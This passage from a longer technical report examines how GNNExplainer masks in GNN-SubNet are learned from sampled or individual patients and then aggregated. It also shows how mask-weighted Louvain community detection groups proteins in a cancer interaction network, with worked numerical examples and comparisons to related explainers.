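For a fixed mask, the average loss in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of $J$, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $J$. Stochastic gradient descent relies on the same property to train models, estimating each update from a small batch of examples. It normally uses a new batch for every update, whereas GNN-SubNet uses the same batch for 50 updates.

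The difference matters because the mask adapts to the patients in the sample. After a few updates, the loss on those patients understates the loss on everyone else, just as a classifier's training accuracy overstates its accuracy on new patients. When a new sample is drawn, the loss tends to rise again. Milchi found this pattern in the plots, where the loss of the single-graph version fell gradually but GNN-SubNet's did not, which Milchi attributes to the redraws.

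An invented example shows how large the jump can be. Suppose a cancer has two subtypes. The model's logit is $4m_A - 2$ for patients with subtype A and $4m_B - 2$ for patients with subtype B, where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the mask values of two proteins. If a sample of ten patients contains only subtype A, the prediction loss raises $m_A$, and the size penalty lowers $m_B$ because no prediction in the sample depends on it. Suppose the values reach 0.9 and 0.2. The prediction loss is then 0.18 for each subtype A patient and 1.46 for each subtype B patient. The total for the current sample is 1.8, but if the sample were redrawn with the mask unchanged, the total would be 8.2 for five patients of each subtype and 14.6 for ten with subtype B.

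During the next 50 epochs, the mask adapts to the new sample and may lose what it learned from the old one. How much it loses depends on how fast it moves. As a rough model, suppose that each epoch moves a mask value a fixed fraction of the way towards the best value for the current sample. The final value is then a weighted average of the random start and the best values for the six samples:

| Fraction moved per epoch | Weight of random start | Weight of first sample | Weight of last sample |
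|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 4% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% | 39% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 92% |

A fast mask is mostly an explanation of the last sample. A slow one treats the six samples almost equally but keeps most of its random starting value. No speed in this model avoids both problems with only six samples and 300 epochs. (A real mask does not move this smoothly, and its proteins affect each other, so the percentages are only illustrative.)

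Milchi's claim that the sampling scheme ensures that the mask converges to an explanation of the entire dataset seems too strong. The scheme's estimates are unbiased, but an estimate from ten patients can still be far off, and the scheme uses each estimate for 50 updates in a row. The loss plotted during a run can't show whether the mask has converged, because it measures the fit to a different group of patients after each redraw.

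### How much of the dataset the mask sees

Suppose the dataset has 500 patients and each draw takes 10 different ones. The sources don't give the number per draw, so 10 is an assumption. Each patient has a 98 percent chance of being left out of one draw and a $0.98^6$, or 88.6 percent, chance of being left out of all six draws in a run. A run is expected to use $500 \times (1 - 0.886)$, or about 57, distinct patients. Ten runs make 60 draws, and $0.98^{60}$ is about 0.30, so the ten runs together use about 70 percent of the patients. The other 150 or so never affect any of the masks.

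Larger samples reach more patients but require more computation, measured here by how many times the classifier processes one patient's graph:

| Patients per sample | New sample every | Distinct patients in one run | Share of dataset in ten runs | Graphs processed per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 epochs | 57 | 70% | 3,000 |
| 25 | 50 epochs | 132 | 95% | 7,500 |
| 50 | 50 epochs | 234 | 99.8% | 15,000 |
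| 100 | 50 epochs | 369 | 100% | 30,000 |
| 10 | 1 epoch | 499 | 100% | 3,000 |
| 500 | never | 500 | 100% | 150,000 |

Drawing ten new patients at every epoch, as in the fifth row, requires no more runs of the classifier than keeping the same ten for 50 epochs, and a single training run then reaches nearly every patient. The last ten patients would affect only the last update. The loss would fluctuate at every epoch instead of jumping every 50, but this is normal for stochastic gradient descent. The loss function doesn't require the interval of 50, so this setting looks easy to improve, although the change would need testing on real data.

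The 70 percent figure also somewhat overstates how well the method works. It describes ten masks together, each fitted to about 57 patients, and no single mask had to work for 350 patients at once. If two subtypes depend on different proteins, averaging ten masks fitted to different mixtures of the subtypes may not give the mask that works best for both.

### A shared mask without sampling

If the dataset is small enough, every update can use every person's graph. *BrainNNExplainer* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2021) does this for brain scans. The nodes are brain regions, and the edge weights are correlations between the regions' activity. One dataset has 35 people with HIV and 35 healthy controls, with 90 regions per person. The other has 52 people with bipolar disorder and 45 controls, with 82 regions per person.

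The regions are the same in everyone, as proteins are in a PPI network, but the edge weights differ from person to person, so the researchers learn a shared edge mask instead of a node mask. Each person's matrix of edge weights $W$ becomes $W \odot \sigma(M)$, with the same $M$ for everyone. For the HIV data, $M$ has 8,100 entries, counting each pair of regions in both directions. An edge mask for the kidney network would need far more.

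The researchers first train a GNN on the original graphs. They then keep that GNN fixed while learning the mask on all the training graphs, and finally train the GNN further on the masked graphs. The loss for the mask has a term for matching the GNN's original predictions, a term for matching the true diagnoses, and size and entropy penalties. In the printed formula, the size penalty is an unweighted sum over the whole mask. For the HIV data, the sum is about 4,050 when every mask value is 0.5, which would overwhelm the prediction terms, so the researchers' code presumably scales it down.

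After the third step, accuracy rose from 74.29 to 77.14 percent on the HIV data and from 71.11 to 75.56 percent on the bipolar data. Cui and colleagues present this as evidence that the mask is a good explanation, but the gains are far too small to support a conclusion about the mask. They used 10 percent of each dataset for testing and averaged over five runs. For HIV, that means seven people per run and 35 test predictions in total, and the two percentages correspond exactly to 26 and 27 correct predictions. The bipolar percentages correspond to 32 and 34 correct out of 45. The third step also changes the GNN, so the higher accuracy comes from a different model than the one the mask was learned to explain.

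The researchers also compared the masked graph of a patient with that of a healthy control. In the HIV example, the patient lacked many connections within the default mode network, a group of brain regions that earlier studies had linked to the disease. The comparison may tell us about these two brains, but both graphs use the same mask, so every difference between them comes from the scans. A shared mask can show which connections the model uses to separate the groups, but not which group has more of them.

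Cui and colleagues then looked for communities in the original and masked graphs and compared them with known neural systems. Five measures of agreement improved by about 5 to 7 percent with the mask. This modestly supports the idea that a shared mask can bring out real structure, but it does not test whether the GNN relies on that structure.

### Which patients, and which labels

GNN-SubNet samples graphs from the whole dataset, so the node mask has to preserve predictions both for patients with the cancer of interest and for patients with other cancers. The mask therefore explains how the model separates the two groups. For example, a protein can get a high value because the model uses it to keep lung cancer patients out of the kidney class, even if its level in kidney tumours is unremarkable. Rajesh's poster from the same Delft project, *Evaluating the explainability of graph neural networks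 for disease subnetwork detection*, describes the mask more narrowly, as a "global explanation for the specific type of cancer".

To explain the predictions for kidney patients alone, one could sample only from them and learn a separate mask from the comparison group. The second mask may be nearly empty if the model predicts "other cancer" by default, as in the three-node example. When the two groups share a mask, the balance between them affects which proteins it keeps.

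Small samples are often unbalanced even when the dataset is not. With 250 patients in each class, a random sample of ten has about an 11 percent chance of containing eight or more from one class. Each run draws six samples, so about half of all runs will include at least one this unbalanced. If that sample comes last, the mask may fit one class much better than the other. In a dataset where 80 percent of patients are in one class, about one sample in ten contains no patients from the other class.

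Drawing five patients from each class would fix this with no drawback. Sampling can also be stratified by other characteristics. *KG-bench*, a benchmark of GNNs that predict new uses for existing drugs, stratified predictions by the model's confidence before sampling which ones to explain. Stratifying patients in the same way would prevent a sample from consisting entirely of easy cases.

The choice of target class $y_i$ also affects how much each patient counts. The gradient of $-\log P$ is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the target class on the masked input. If the target is the true diagnosis, a correctly classified patient with $p = 0.95$ has a factor of 0.05, while a misclassified patient with $p = 0.1$ has a factor of 0.9. In a sample with eight patients of the first kind and two of the second, the factors of the two misclassified patients add up to 1.8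 and those of the other eight to only 0.4. With a classifier that is about 75 percent accurate, like the GINs that Milchi trained, the mask could therefore reflect how to correct the model's mistakes more than how the model makes its predictions.

The model's own predictions are therefore the better target for a global explanation. Ying and colleagues define their objective for the predicted class, and GNN-SubNet seems to do the same, judging by Milchi's description of the loss. Patients near the decision boundary still have the most influence because their probabilities are closest to one half. That seems reasonable, since a poor mask is more likely to change their predictions than those of other patients.

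Neither target gives a useful mask if the model predicts the same class for every patient, as some of Janczak's models did. With predicted labels, almost any mask preserves the prediction, so the size penalty lowers all the mask values, and any ranking that remains comes largely from the random initial values. With true labels, half the patients in a balanced dataset have a target that the model never predicts, and the mask favours proteins that would raise that class's probability. The resulting list of proteins could look more convincing than the one from predicted labels, but the model would not be using those proteins to tell patients apart.

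### Choosing the sample size and the number of epochs

The smallest group the explanation should cover is a good guide to sample size. If a subtype makes up 5 percent of 500 patients, a random sample of 10 misses it 60 percent of the time, and a sample of 50 misses it about 7 percent of the time. Six samples of 10 will usually include someone with the subtype, but perhaps only in an early sample whose effect on the mask has faded. Drawing a new sample at every epoch reduces this problem, because the subtype then appears throughout the run, in proportion to its share of the dataset.

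Larger samples can also make the optimization steps larger, because GNN-SubNet adds the losses instead of averaging them. With plain gradient descent, doubling the sample roughly doubles each step, so an analyst comparing samples of 10 and 50 graphs would also be comparing different step sizes. Dividing the loss by the sample size removes this effect, and Adam largely removes it by rescaling its steps automatically.

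The number of epochs is hard to interpret without the learning rate, which was 0.001 in the original GNNExplainer experiments. *Explainable Multimodal Graph Isomorphism Network for Interpreting Sex Differences in Adolescent Neurodevelopment* applies GNNExplainer to a GIN trained on brain scans, using 150 epochs, a learning rate of 0.5 and a weight of 200 on the feature size penalty. Its optimization steps could be hundreds of times larger than those in the original experiments, so epochs in the two studies are not comparable. Milchi kept GNN-SubNet's settings for lack of time and recommends a systematic search for better ones.

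Doubling the run to 600 epochs, with ten patients per sample and a redraw every 50 epochs, raises the expected number of distinct patients from 57 to 108, but the final 50 updates still use only the last ten patients. Gradually reducing the learning rate would limit those patients' influence, as would averaging the mask over the later part of the run.

To judge any of these settings, an analyst can set aside a fixed, balanced group of patients, leave them out of the mask updates, and compute their average loss about every ten epochs. Because the group stays the same, its loss can't jump due to a change of patients. If the loss is still falling at epoch 300, the run is too short. If it rises and falls with each new training sample, the samples are too small or the steps too large.

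## Combining masks learned one graph at a time

Learning a separate mask for each patient removes the need to choose a sample size or a redraw interval. Milchi did this by removing GNN-SubNet's sampling scheme and keeping its loss, penalties and 300 epochs. Each mask has to preserve only one patient's prediction, and a dataset of $D$ patients gives $D$ local masks. A simple rule then combines them, protein by protein, into an aggregated mask.

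### The mean, the median and their cost

Let $m_{i,v}$ be the value of protein $v$ in patient $i$'s mask. Milchi tried two rules:

$$\text{mean}_v = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} m_{i,v} \qquad\qquad \text{median}_v = \operatorname{median}\big(m_{1,v},\dots,m_{D,v}\big)$$

Milchi expected the mean to suit values with a roughly normal distribution, and the median to cope better with skewed values and outliers. Outliers seem a minor concern here because mask values lie between 0 and 1, so one patient in 500 can change the mean by at most 0.002. It matters more whether a protein's values form two clusters, one near 0 and one near 1. If they do, the median depends on which cluster is larger, and a few patients can move it from one end of the scale to the other.

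The mean also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the sigmoid. Mask logits of 4 and −1 correspond to mask values of 0.98 and 0.27, which average 0.63. Averaging the logits first gives 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a mask value of 0.82. Averaging the mask values is safer, because a logit has no upper limit and one extreme logit could dominate the result.

Local masks require much more computation than a shared mask learned from small samples. With 500 patients, the classifier processes 50 times as many patient graphs for local masks as for a shared mask learned from ten patients per sample. A shared mask that uses all 500 patients at every update requires the same number of graphs as local masks.

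In return, the local masks are more flexible. No mask depends on another, so several machines can learn them at once. A new patient requires only one new mask, whereas a shared mask would need refitting. 500 masks of 4,780 numbers each take very little space to store, and an analyst can try any number of combination rules on them without running the classifier again.

### Two subgroups or two interchangeable proteins

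Suppose that the prediction depends on protein A for 60 percent of patients and on protein B for the other 40 percent. As in the earlier example with two subtypes, the model's logit is $4m_A - 2$ for the first group and $4m_B - 2$ for the second. Ideal local masks would give A and B the values 1 and 0 in the first group, and 0 and 1 in the second. The three kinds of global mask then differ as follows:

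| Global mask | A | B | Average prediction loss | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of local masks | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 60% |
| Median of local masks | 1 | 0 | 0.93 | 60% |
| Shared mask | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 100% |

The shared mask keeps both proteins because dropping B would raise the average prediction loss by 0.8 and, on the kidney network, reduce the size penalty by only about 0.0002. This penalty is so weak that even a protein needed by just one patient in 500 would be worth keeping. A shared mask therefore tends to include every protein that any patient's prediction requires, although a small sample may miss proteins that few patients need.

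The mean gives the share of patients who need each protein, but it works badly as a mask. Scaling B by 0.4 gives the second group a logit of −0.4, which reverses their predictions. Dividing both means by the larger one gives 1 and 0.67, which preserves every patient's prediction and the ranking. The result of any test that applies an aggregated mask to patients' data therefore depends on how the mask is scaled.

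Even when read as a share, the mean can understate how widely the model uses a protein, because masks on standardised data tend to give a protein a low value in patients with average levels of it. If only 30 percent of patients have unusual levels of a protein, its mean may be about 0.3 even though the model uses that protein in the same way for everyone.

Real local masks are also less clean than those in the example. Suppose the proteins that a patient needs reach 0.9, but the others stay around 0.5 because the size penalty is too weak to lower them. The means are then 0.74 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.50 for an irrelevant protein C. The medians are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, so the median no longer distinguishes B from C. The mean keeps the right order but makes the differences smaller, which may help explain why Milchi found the mean masks the least sparse.

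Now suppose that all patients are alike and proteins A and B carry the same information, with a logit of $4\max(m_A, m_B) - 2$. As in the earlier redundancy example, each local mask keeps whichever protein had the higher starting mask value. With independent random starts, about half the masks keep A and half keep B, so both means are about 0.5. The median is higher for whichever protein more masks happened to keep, and a single run of the shared mask keeps one of the two by chance.

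The mean would also be 0.5 for both proteins if half the patients needed A and the other half needed B. To tell the two situations apart, an analyst can rerun the explainer on the same patients from new starting values. If the proteins are interchangeable, the mask for a given patient will switch between them, while real differences between patients will persist. The analyst can also apply one patient's mask to another patient, which preserves the prediction if the proteins are interchangeable but not if the patients need different ones.

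Both tests require independent starting values. Milchi recommends fixing the random seed to make results reproducible, but the starting values would not be independent if every patient had the same starting mask. All patients would keep A, for instance, and the mean would be 1 for A and 0 for B. An irrelevant protein that started high would start high for everyone, so averaging would not remove the error. Using a different seed for each patient and recording it makes the results reproducible while keeping the starting values independent.

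### Prototypes, counts and ranks

When the graphs differ, an analyst must first decide which nodes correspond to each other. Ying and colleagues propose a way to do this for GNNExplainer. They average the representations of all nodes in a class, choose the real node closest to that average, and use its explanation as a reference. They then align each of the other explanations with the reference by finding a matrix $P$ that minimises

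$$\big|P^\top A_v P - A^*\big| + \big|P^\top X_v - X^*\big|$$

where $A_v$ and $X_v$ hold the edges and features of the explanation to be aligned, and $A^*$ and $X^*$ hold those of the reference. $P$ contains fractional matches between the two sets of nodes. The median of the aligned edge tables is the prototype for the class.

Ying and colleagues describe this for ten explanations from one class. In one example, the prototype for mutagenic molecules contains the NO₂ group. They say that noise and varied neighbourhoods make the alignment difficult, and that the problem is closely related to finding the largest subgraph common to several graphs, which is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case quickly).

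When patients' graphs share one PPI network, they need no alignment, so the method reduces to taking a median. Using a real patient as the reference is still useful. In the two-subgroup example, the mean mask of 0.6 and 0.4 matches no patient's mask. Choosing the patient whose mask is closest to all the others would give 1 and 0, a mask that works for everyone in that patient's subgroup.

Explanations can also be combined by counting, as *XGDAG* (Mastropietro, De Carlo and Anagnostopoulos, 2023) does to find genes associated with a disease. Its GNN classifies the genes in a PPI network of 19,761 genes, so each explanation is for the prediction about one gene instead of one patient. XGDAG explains the prediction for each gene already linked to the disease, and keeps only the genes in that explanation that the model labels "likely positive". For each remaining gene $i$, it counts the explanations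 the gene appears in, $M_i$, and adds up the gene's importance scores, $S_i$. It ranks genes by $M_i$ and uses $S_i$ to break ties.

To use this rule on patients, an analyst could list the 50 highest-scoring proteins for each patient and count how often each protein appears. A protein in 300 lists with a score of 0.6 would rank above one in 299 lists with a score of 0.95, even though its summed score is lower (180 versus 284). Counting prevents patients with unusually high mask scores from dominating the ranking, but the result depends on the length of the lists. If a patient's scores are nearly equal, many of the 50 proteins make the list by chance.

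In tests on several diseases, Mastropietro and colleagues found that their full method recovered disease genes better than the same explainers did without the "likely positive" label. This supports using the filter, but both versions used the same counting rule, so the tests do not show whether counting is better than averaging. The patient setting has no obvious equivalent of the filter.

An analyst can also combine ranks. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) apply two explainers to the same graph, which represents the possible paths through a computer program. Their RankFusion method replaces each explainer's edge scores with ranks. If an edge's two ranks differ by less than a set percentage of the number of edges, the edge gets the larger rank. Otherwise it gets the rank from the explainer whose chosen subgraphs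 give the classifier higher accuracy.

The fused ranking from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation preserved the classifier's accuracy slightly better than either explainer alone, at every subgraph size. Both explainers score inputs using gradients of the model's output. GNNExplainer was the least accurate of the five explainers that Shokouhinejad and colleagues tested.

RankFusion combines methods, so its results provide little evidence about combining masks from different patients. Ranks could still help when some patients' masks run from 0.1 to 0.9 and others only from 0.48 to 0.52, because the masks with the wider range would otherwise determine most of the combined ranking. But ranks can also turn tiny differences into large ones. In a nearly flat mask, the highest and lowest of 4,780 proteins may differ only because of their starting values, yet their ranks would be 1 and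 4,780.

The accuracy check in RankFusion suggests a precaution for any of these rules. Before combining the masks, an analyst can check whether each one preserves its own patient's prediction. A mask that does not should be refitted, or left out and reported as a failure.

### Predicting masks for new patients

Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, avoid optimising a new mask for every graph. Their method, PGExplainer, trains one small neural network to produce edge masks for all graphs. For an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, this network takes the two representations that the GNN has computed, $z_i$ and $z_j$, and returns a score:

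$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i; z_j]\big)$$

The sigmoid of $\omega_{ij}$ is the probability of keeping the edge. During training, PGExplainer draws random subgraphs using these probabilities and runs the GNN on them. It then adjusts the small network so that the predictions match those for the full graphs. To keep the process differentiable, it gives each sampled edge the weight

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

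where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. As the temperature $\tau$ falls towards 0, the weights approach 0 or 1. The small network has the same number of parameters however large the graph is, and one pass through it gives the mask for a new graph.

Luo and colleagues compared the speed of PGExplainer and GNNExplainer on the 4,337 molecules that Ying and colleagues also used. GNNExplainer took 410 milliseconds per molecule, and PGExplainer took about 10 milliseconds after training. The reported time for PGExplainer including training is about 43 seconds. If that time is spent only once for the whole dataset, PGExplainer becomes faster overall after about 107 molecules. The molecules have about 30 atoms on average, so these times don't show how long either method would take on the kidney network.

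PGExplainer was also better at giving high scores to the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which the researchers treated as the correct answer. Its AUC, the chance that a correct edge scores higher than an incorrect one, was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for GNNExplainer. On synthetic graphs with planted shapes, the AUCs were 0.93 and 0.74. The doubts about known answers in earlier benchmarks also apply here.

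PGExplainer produces a separate mask for each patient, so an analyst would still need to combine them by a mean, median or other rule to get a global mask. PGExplainer does not score node features. One could adapt it to learn a node mask by computing each protein's value from $z_v$ alone. This seems reasonable for a GIN that sums over nodes, since two proteins with the same final representation contribute equally to the total. It would be less suitable for a model with separate final weights for each protein.

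The small network may also work badly for patients unlike those it learned from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* that such methods learn only how the GNN behaves on the training data, and give irrelevant explanations when the distribution changes. This could happen with patients from another hospital, whose measurements come from a different laboratory. Optimising a new mask for each patient avoids this problem but takes more computation.

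### Explanations that separate the classes

A protein that is important for classifying most kidney patients may be just as important for classifying the comparison group, and averaging masks within one class cannot reveal this. Lv and Chen (2023) give an example from molecules in *On Data-Aware Global Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. GNNExplainer identified a carbon ring with an NO₂ group as an explanation for the mutagenic class, and the model scored this structure 0.99998 for that class. The structure occurred in 91.2 percent of the mutagenic molecules, but also in 84.1 percent of the others.

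Their method, DAG-Explainer, searches for subgraphs that occur in the data and separate the classes. It scores a set of candidate subgraphs $E$ by

$$J(E) = F(E) + \lambda_1 S(E) + \lambda_2 D(E) + \lambda_3 Z(E)$$

$F$ is the average score the model gives the subgraphs for the target class when each is the whole input. $S$ is higher when more of the graphs that the model assigns to that class contain at least one of the subgraphs. $D$ is higher when fewer graphs from other classes contain them, and $Z$ is higher when the set is smaller. The search is partly random, so Lv and Chen ran it 1,000 times. Each subgraph received votes from the runs that selected it, and they chose the set whose members had the highest average vote.

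They also asked 40 postgraduate students to use the explanations to predict the model's decisions. On two datasets with explanations for both classes, the students were right 85 to 91 percent of the time with DAG-Explainer, and 82 to 90 percent with an earlier method, Glocal. On the molecules, they were right only 61 to 62 percent of the time with DAG-Explainer, which Lv and Chen attribute to the task requiring chemical knowledge. The students were most accurate with DAG-Explainer throughout, but often by a small margin.

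DAG-Explainer cannot be used directly on patients who share one network. Every patient's graph contains every subgraph of the PPI network, so all candidates would occur equally often in each class. An analyst could instead compare how often a protein has a high mask value in each class. If protein A's mask value exceeds 0.8 in 90 percent of kidney cancer patients and 10 percent of the comparison group, the model probably relies on it mainly to recognise kidney cancer.

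However, a protein could have equal percentages and still separate the classes. The model might predict kidney cancer when the protein's level is high and another cancer when it is low. The protein would then be important in both groups, and its mask values could be high in both. To see the difference, the analyst needs to look at the protein measurements alongside the masks.

### Combining within classes and subgroups

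Combining the masks separately for each class avoids mixing explanations of different predictions. Suppose the model needs protein A to classify every kidney cancer patient, but predicts "other cancer" by default, without needing any proteins. A's mask value is then 1 for kidney patients and 0 for the comparison patients. If half the patients have kidney cancer, the mean over all patients is 0.5. If only 20 percent do, the mean falls to 0.2 and the median to 0, although the model has not changed. Within the kidney class, the mean and median are 1 in both cases.

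Masks should be grouped by the model's predicted class if each mask explains that prediction. If masks were grouped by true class, a patient with kidney cancer whom the model assigns to the comparison group would add a mask explaining the wrong prediction to the cancer group. If a study requires one overall mask, averaging the two class means prevents the larger class from dominating.

Patients could be divided further by known subtype, hospital or tumour stage. When no division is known in advance, Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping the graphs before explaining them. Their OPEN method clusters the training graphs by structure and node features, then samples subgraphs from each group to learn how the GNN behaves there. If all patients share a network, clustering by structure would put them in one group, so only their measurements could separate them.

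Clustering the local masks would be more direct, because it groups patients by what their predictions depend on. But interchangeable proteins can create clusters that reflect only the random starts. Averaging each patient's masks over several runs before clustering makes this less likely. Checking the clusters on new runs is also useful, because a clustering algorithm can divide patients into groups even when no real groups exist.

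A mean should come with information about the spread, because a mean of 0.5 could result from 500 values of 0.5 or from 250 zeros and 250 ones. The standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A histogram, or the share of patients above a fixed threshold, makes the difference easier to see.

With several runs per patient, an analyst can also separate variation between patients from variation between runs. If half the patients need A and half need B, each patient's mask stays the same from run to run, and all the variation is between patients. If A and B are interchangeable, every patient's average is close to 0.5, and nearly all the variation is between runs. A single run per patient gives the same standard deviation in both cases.

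Averages over small subgroups are less certain. If 60 percent of 500 patients need a protein, the standard error of that share is about 2 percentage points. For a subgroup of 25 patients, it is about 10 points, so a difference between 60 and 50 percent could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing a rule

The choice depends on what the analyst wants to know:

| Question | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
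| Which proteins does any patient's prediction need? | Shared mask fitted to all patients |
| What share of patients need a given protein? | Count above a fixed threshold, or the mean if local masks are close to 0 or 1 |
| Which proteins do most patients need? | Median |
| Which proteins often rank near the top, whatever the scale of each mask? | Count of appearances in top lists, or average rank |
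| What does a typical explanation look like? | The real patient's mask closest to the others |
| Which proteins matter mainly for one class? | Separate means for each class, compared |

Quantiles other than the median can detect smaller groups. For example, a protein's 0.9 quantile is high if more than 10 percent of patients have a high value for it. Milchi suggests searching for the quantile that gives the best metric scores. But the quantile determines how small a subgroup can be and still affect the result, so it seems better to choose it based on the size of the smallest subgroup of interest, before looking at any scores.

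High quantiles are also more sensitive to noise than the mean. Suppose an irrelevant protein's mask value ends anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on its random start. Its mean across patients is about 0.5, but its 0.95 quantile is 0.68, which could rank it above proteins the model uses. Averaging ten runs for each patient before taking the quantile would lower the quantile to about 0.56.

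## Turning node importance into subnetworks by weighted community detection

GNN-SubNet uses the finished mask, whether shared or aggregated, to weight the edges of the PPI network and then splits the network into communities, both without running the classifier again.

### From node values to edge weights

In *Ensemble-GNN*, Pfeifer and colleagues call the edge weights "edge relevance scores" but give no formula for them, and GNN-SubNet's README gives none either. There are at least three reasonable rules for combining the importance of an edge's two proteins, and they treat an edge between an important and an unimportant protein quite differently:

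| Rule | Importance 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the mean, one important protein raises the weight of all its edges, including those to proteins the model does not use. The other two rules give a high weight only if both proteins are important.

The package returns both `node_mask` and `edge_mask`, so after a single run users should be able to tell which rule their version applies by comparing a few edges with the values of their endpoints. After several runs, the result can also depend on whether node values are averaged before or after they are combined. Suppose protein A gets 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in another, while B gets 0.1 and then 0.9. Multiplying their averages, both 0.5, gives 0.25, but averaging the products from the two runs gives 0.09. The mean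 rule gives 0.5 in either order.

A node mask leaves the edges unchanged, so none of these weights measures whether the model uses the interaction itself. More accurately, each weight is the importance of the edge's endpoints.

The examples below use the mean.

### Weighted modularity

A community is a group of nodes with more edge weight between them than one would expect. Weighted modularity makes "expected" precise. The strength of node $i$, written $k_i$, is the sum of the weights of its edges, and $m$ is the total edge weight in the network. If the weight were spread at random while every node kept its strength, nodes $i$ and $j$ would share a weight of about $k_i k_j / 2m$. Adding up the difference between actual and expected weight within each group gives

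$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{m} - \left(\frac{S_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $W_c$ is the edge weight inside group $c$ and $S_c$ is the sum of its nodes' strengths. Putting the whole network in one group gives $Q = 0$.

A network of seven proteins shows how this works. A, B and C all interact with one another and have an importance of 0.9 each. D, E and F also form a triangle, with an importance of 0.3 each. A seventh protein, X, has an importance of 0.5 and interacts with C and D only. The edges within ABC then weigh 0.9, those within DEF weigh 0.3, X–C weighs 0.7 and X–D weighs 0.4. The total, $m$, is 4.7. There are three obvious places for X:

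| Division | Modularity |
|---|---|
| ABC, DEF, X alone | 0.276 |
| ABCX, DEF | 0.273 |
| ABC, DEFX | 0.307 |

### The two phases of the Louvain algorithm

Even a small network has too many possible divisions to try them all. The Louvain algorithm, probably the most common way to look for a good one, improves the division one node at a time. (GNN-SubNet's documentation does not name the algorithm that the package uses. Its `communities` argument presumably switches this step off, and an analyst could then apply any algorithm to the edge weights.)

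BioNeuralNet's *Subgraph Detection & Biomarkers*, the documentation of a Python package for molecular networks, describes the two phases. Every node starts as its own community. In the first phase, the algorithm takes each node $v$ out of its community in turn and computes what $Q$ would gain if $v$ joined each neighbouring community:

$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{v,\text{in}}}{m} - \frac{\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, k_v}{2m^2}$$

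Here $k_{v,\text{in}}$ is the weight of the edges from $v$ to that community, and $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the total strength of the community's nodes. The algorithm moves the node to the community with the largest gain, and keeps cycling through the nodes until no move produces a gain. In the second phase, it turns each community into a "super-node", adds up the edge weights between communities, and starts again on the smaller network.

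On the seven proteins, taken in the order A to F and then X, the first pass goes as follows:

- A joins B (gain 0.118) rather than C (0.090), because C's edge to X gives it a higher strength. B stays.
- C joins A and B (0.179).
- D joins X (0.060) rather than E or F (0.050 each), because X–D is D's heaviest edge.
- E joins F (0.056). F and X stay where they are.

The communities are now ABC, DX and EF. In the second pass, D moves to EF because this gains 0.100, compared with 0.060 for staying with X. This leaves X alone. Joining ABC would change the modularity by −0.003 and joining DEF would change it by +0.030, so X joins DEF. A third pass changes nothing. In the second phase, the two communities become super-nodes with a weight of 0.7 between them. Merging them would lower the modularity by 0.307, so the algorithm stops.

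### Why X joins the less important group

X ends up with the less important proteins, although its heavier edge leads to C, because the formula subtracts the expected weight from the actual weight. X has a strength of 1.1 and ABC has a total strength of 6.1, so the expected weight between them is $1.1 \times 6.1 / 9.4$, or 0.714. The actual weight is slightly less, at 0.7. DEF has a total strength of only 2.2, so the expected weight is 0.257, well below the actual weight of 0.4. High importance gives the proteins in ABC high strengths, which raises the expected weight that a new member's edges to them have to exceed.

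Making X itself more important does not put it with A, B and C. At an importance of 0.9, equal to theirs, X would gain −0.005 by joining them and +0.048 by joining DEF. X goes to DEF at any importance above about 0.05. The product and minimum rules lead to the same choice, and so does raising every weight to the fourth power to exaggerate the differences.

GNN-SubNet uses modularity to find groups whose internal weight is high relative to their strength, wherever they lie on the importance scale. It does not necessarily gather the most important proteins into one subnetwork, so a protein near the top of the mask can end up in a subnetwork near the bottom of the ranking. An analyst who reads only the top subnetwork will miss it. An easy precaution is to list the highest-scoring proteins next to the subnetworks, along with each protein's community.

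Other algorithms can place X differently. NetworkX, a Python library for network analysis, also offers Infomap, which finds regions where a random walk tends to stay by choosing the division that gives the shortest description of the walk. A walker at X moves to C with probability 0.64 and to D with probability 0.36. Grouping X with ABC rather than DEF shortens the description by about 0.13 bits per step, so Infomap's criterion favours ABC, the more important group.

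Alternatively, the analyst could drop all proteins below a cut-off and see which of the rest are connected. A cut-off of 0.5 leaves A, B, C and X as one connected group. This fits the idea of an "important subnetwork" better than modularity does, but it brings back the arbitrary cut-off that GNN-SubNet had avoided.

### Flat masks and two controls

Multiplying every edge weight by the same number does not change the communities. If all weights double, then $k_{v,\text{in}}$, $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$, $k_v$ and $m$ all double. In both terms of the gain formula, the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor, so every gain stays the same. The mask therefore affects the communities only through relative differences between proteins. A mask of 0.9 for every protein produces the same communities as a mask of 0.2 for every protein or no mask at all.

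A nearly uniform mask therefore returns roughly the communities of the unweighted PPI network, because small differences in weight change the modularity of any division only slightly and can change a choice only if it was already close. In the seven-protein network with equal weights, adding X to either group raises modularity by 0.016, an exact tie. With importances of 0.51 for ABC, 0.49 for DEF and 0.5 for X, adding X to ABC raises it by 0.015 and adding X to DEF by 0.016, so X goes to DEF. The 0.02 difference in importance that broke the tie could easily come from random starting values.

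It is not entirely clear how flat real masks are. Janczak measured a mean sparsity of 0.034 for GIN, where 0 means that all nodes count equally. But with 4,780 proteins, a mask that drops a quarter of them and weights the rest equally would score about the same.

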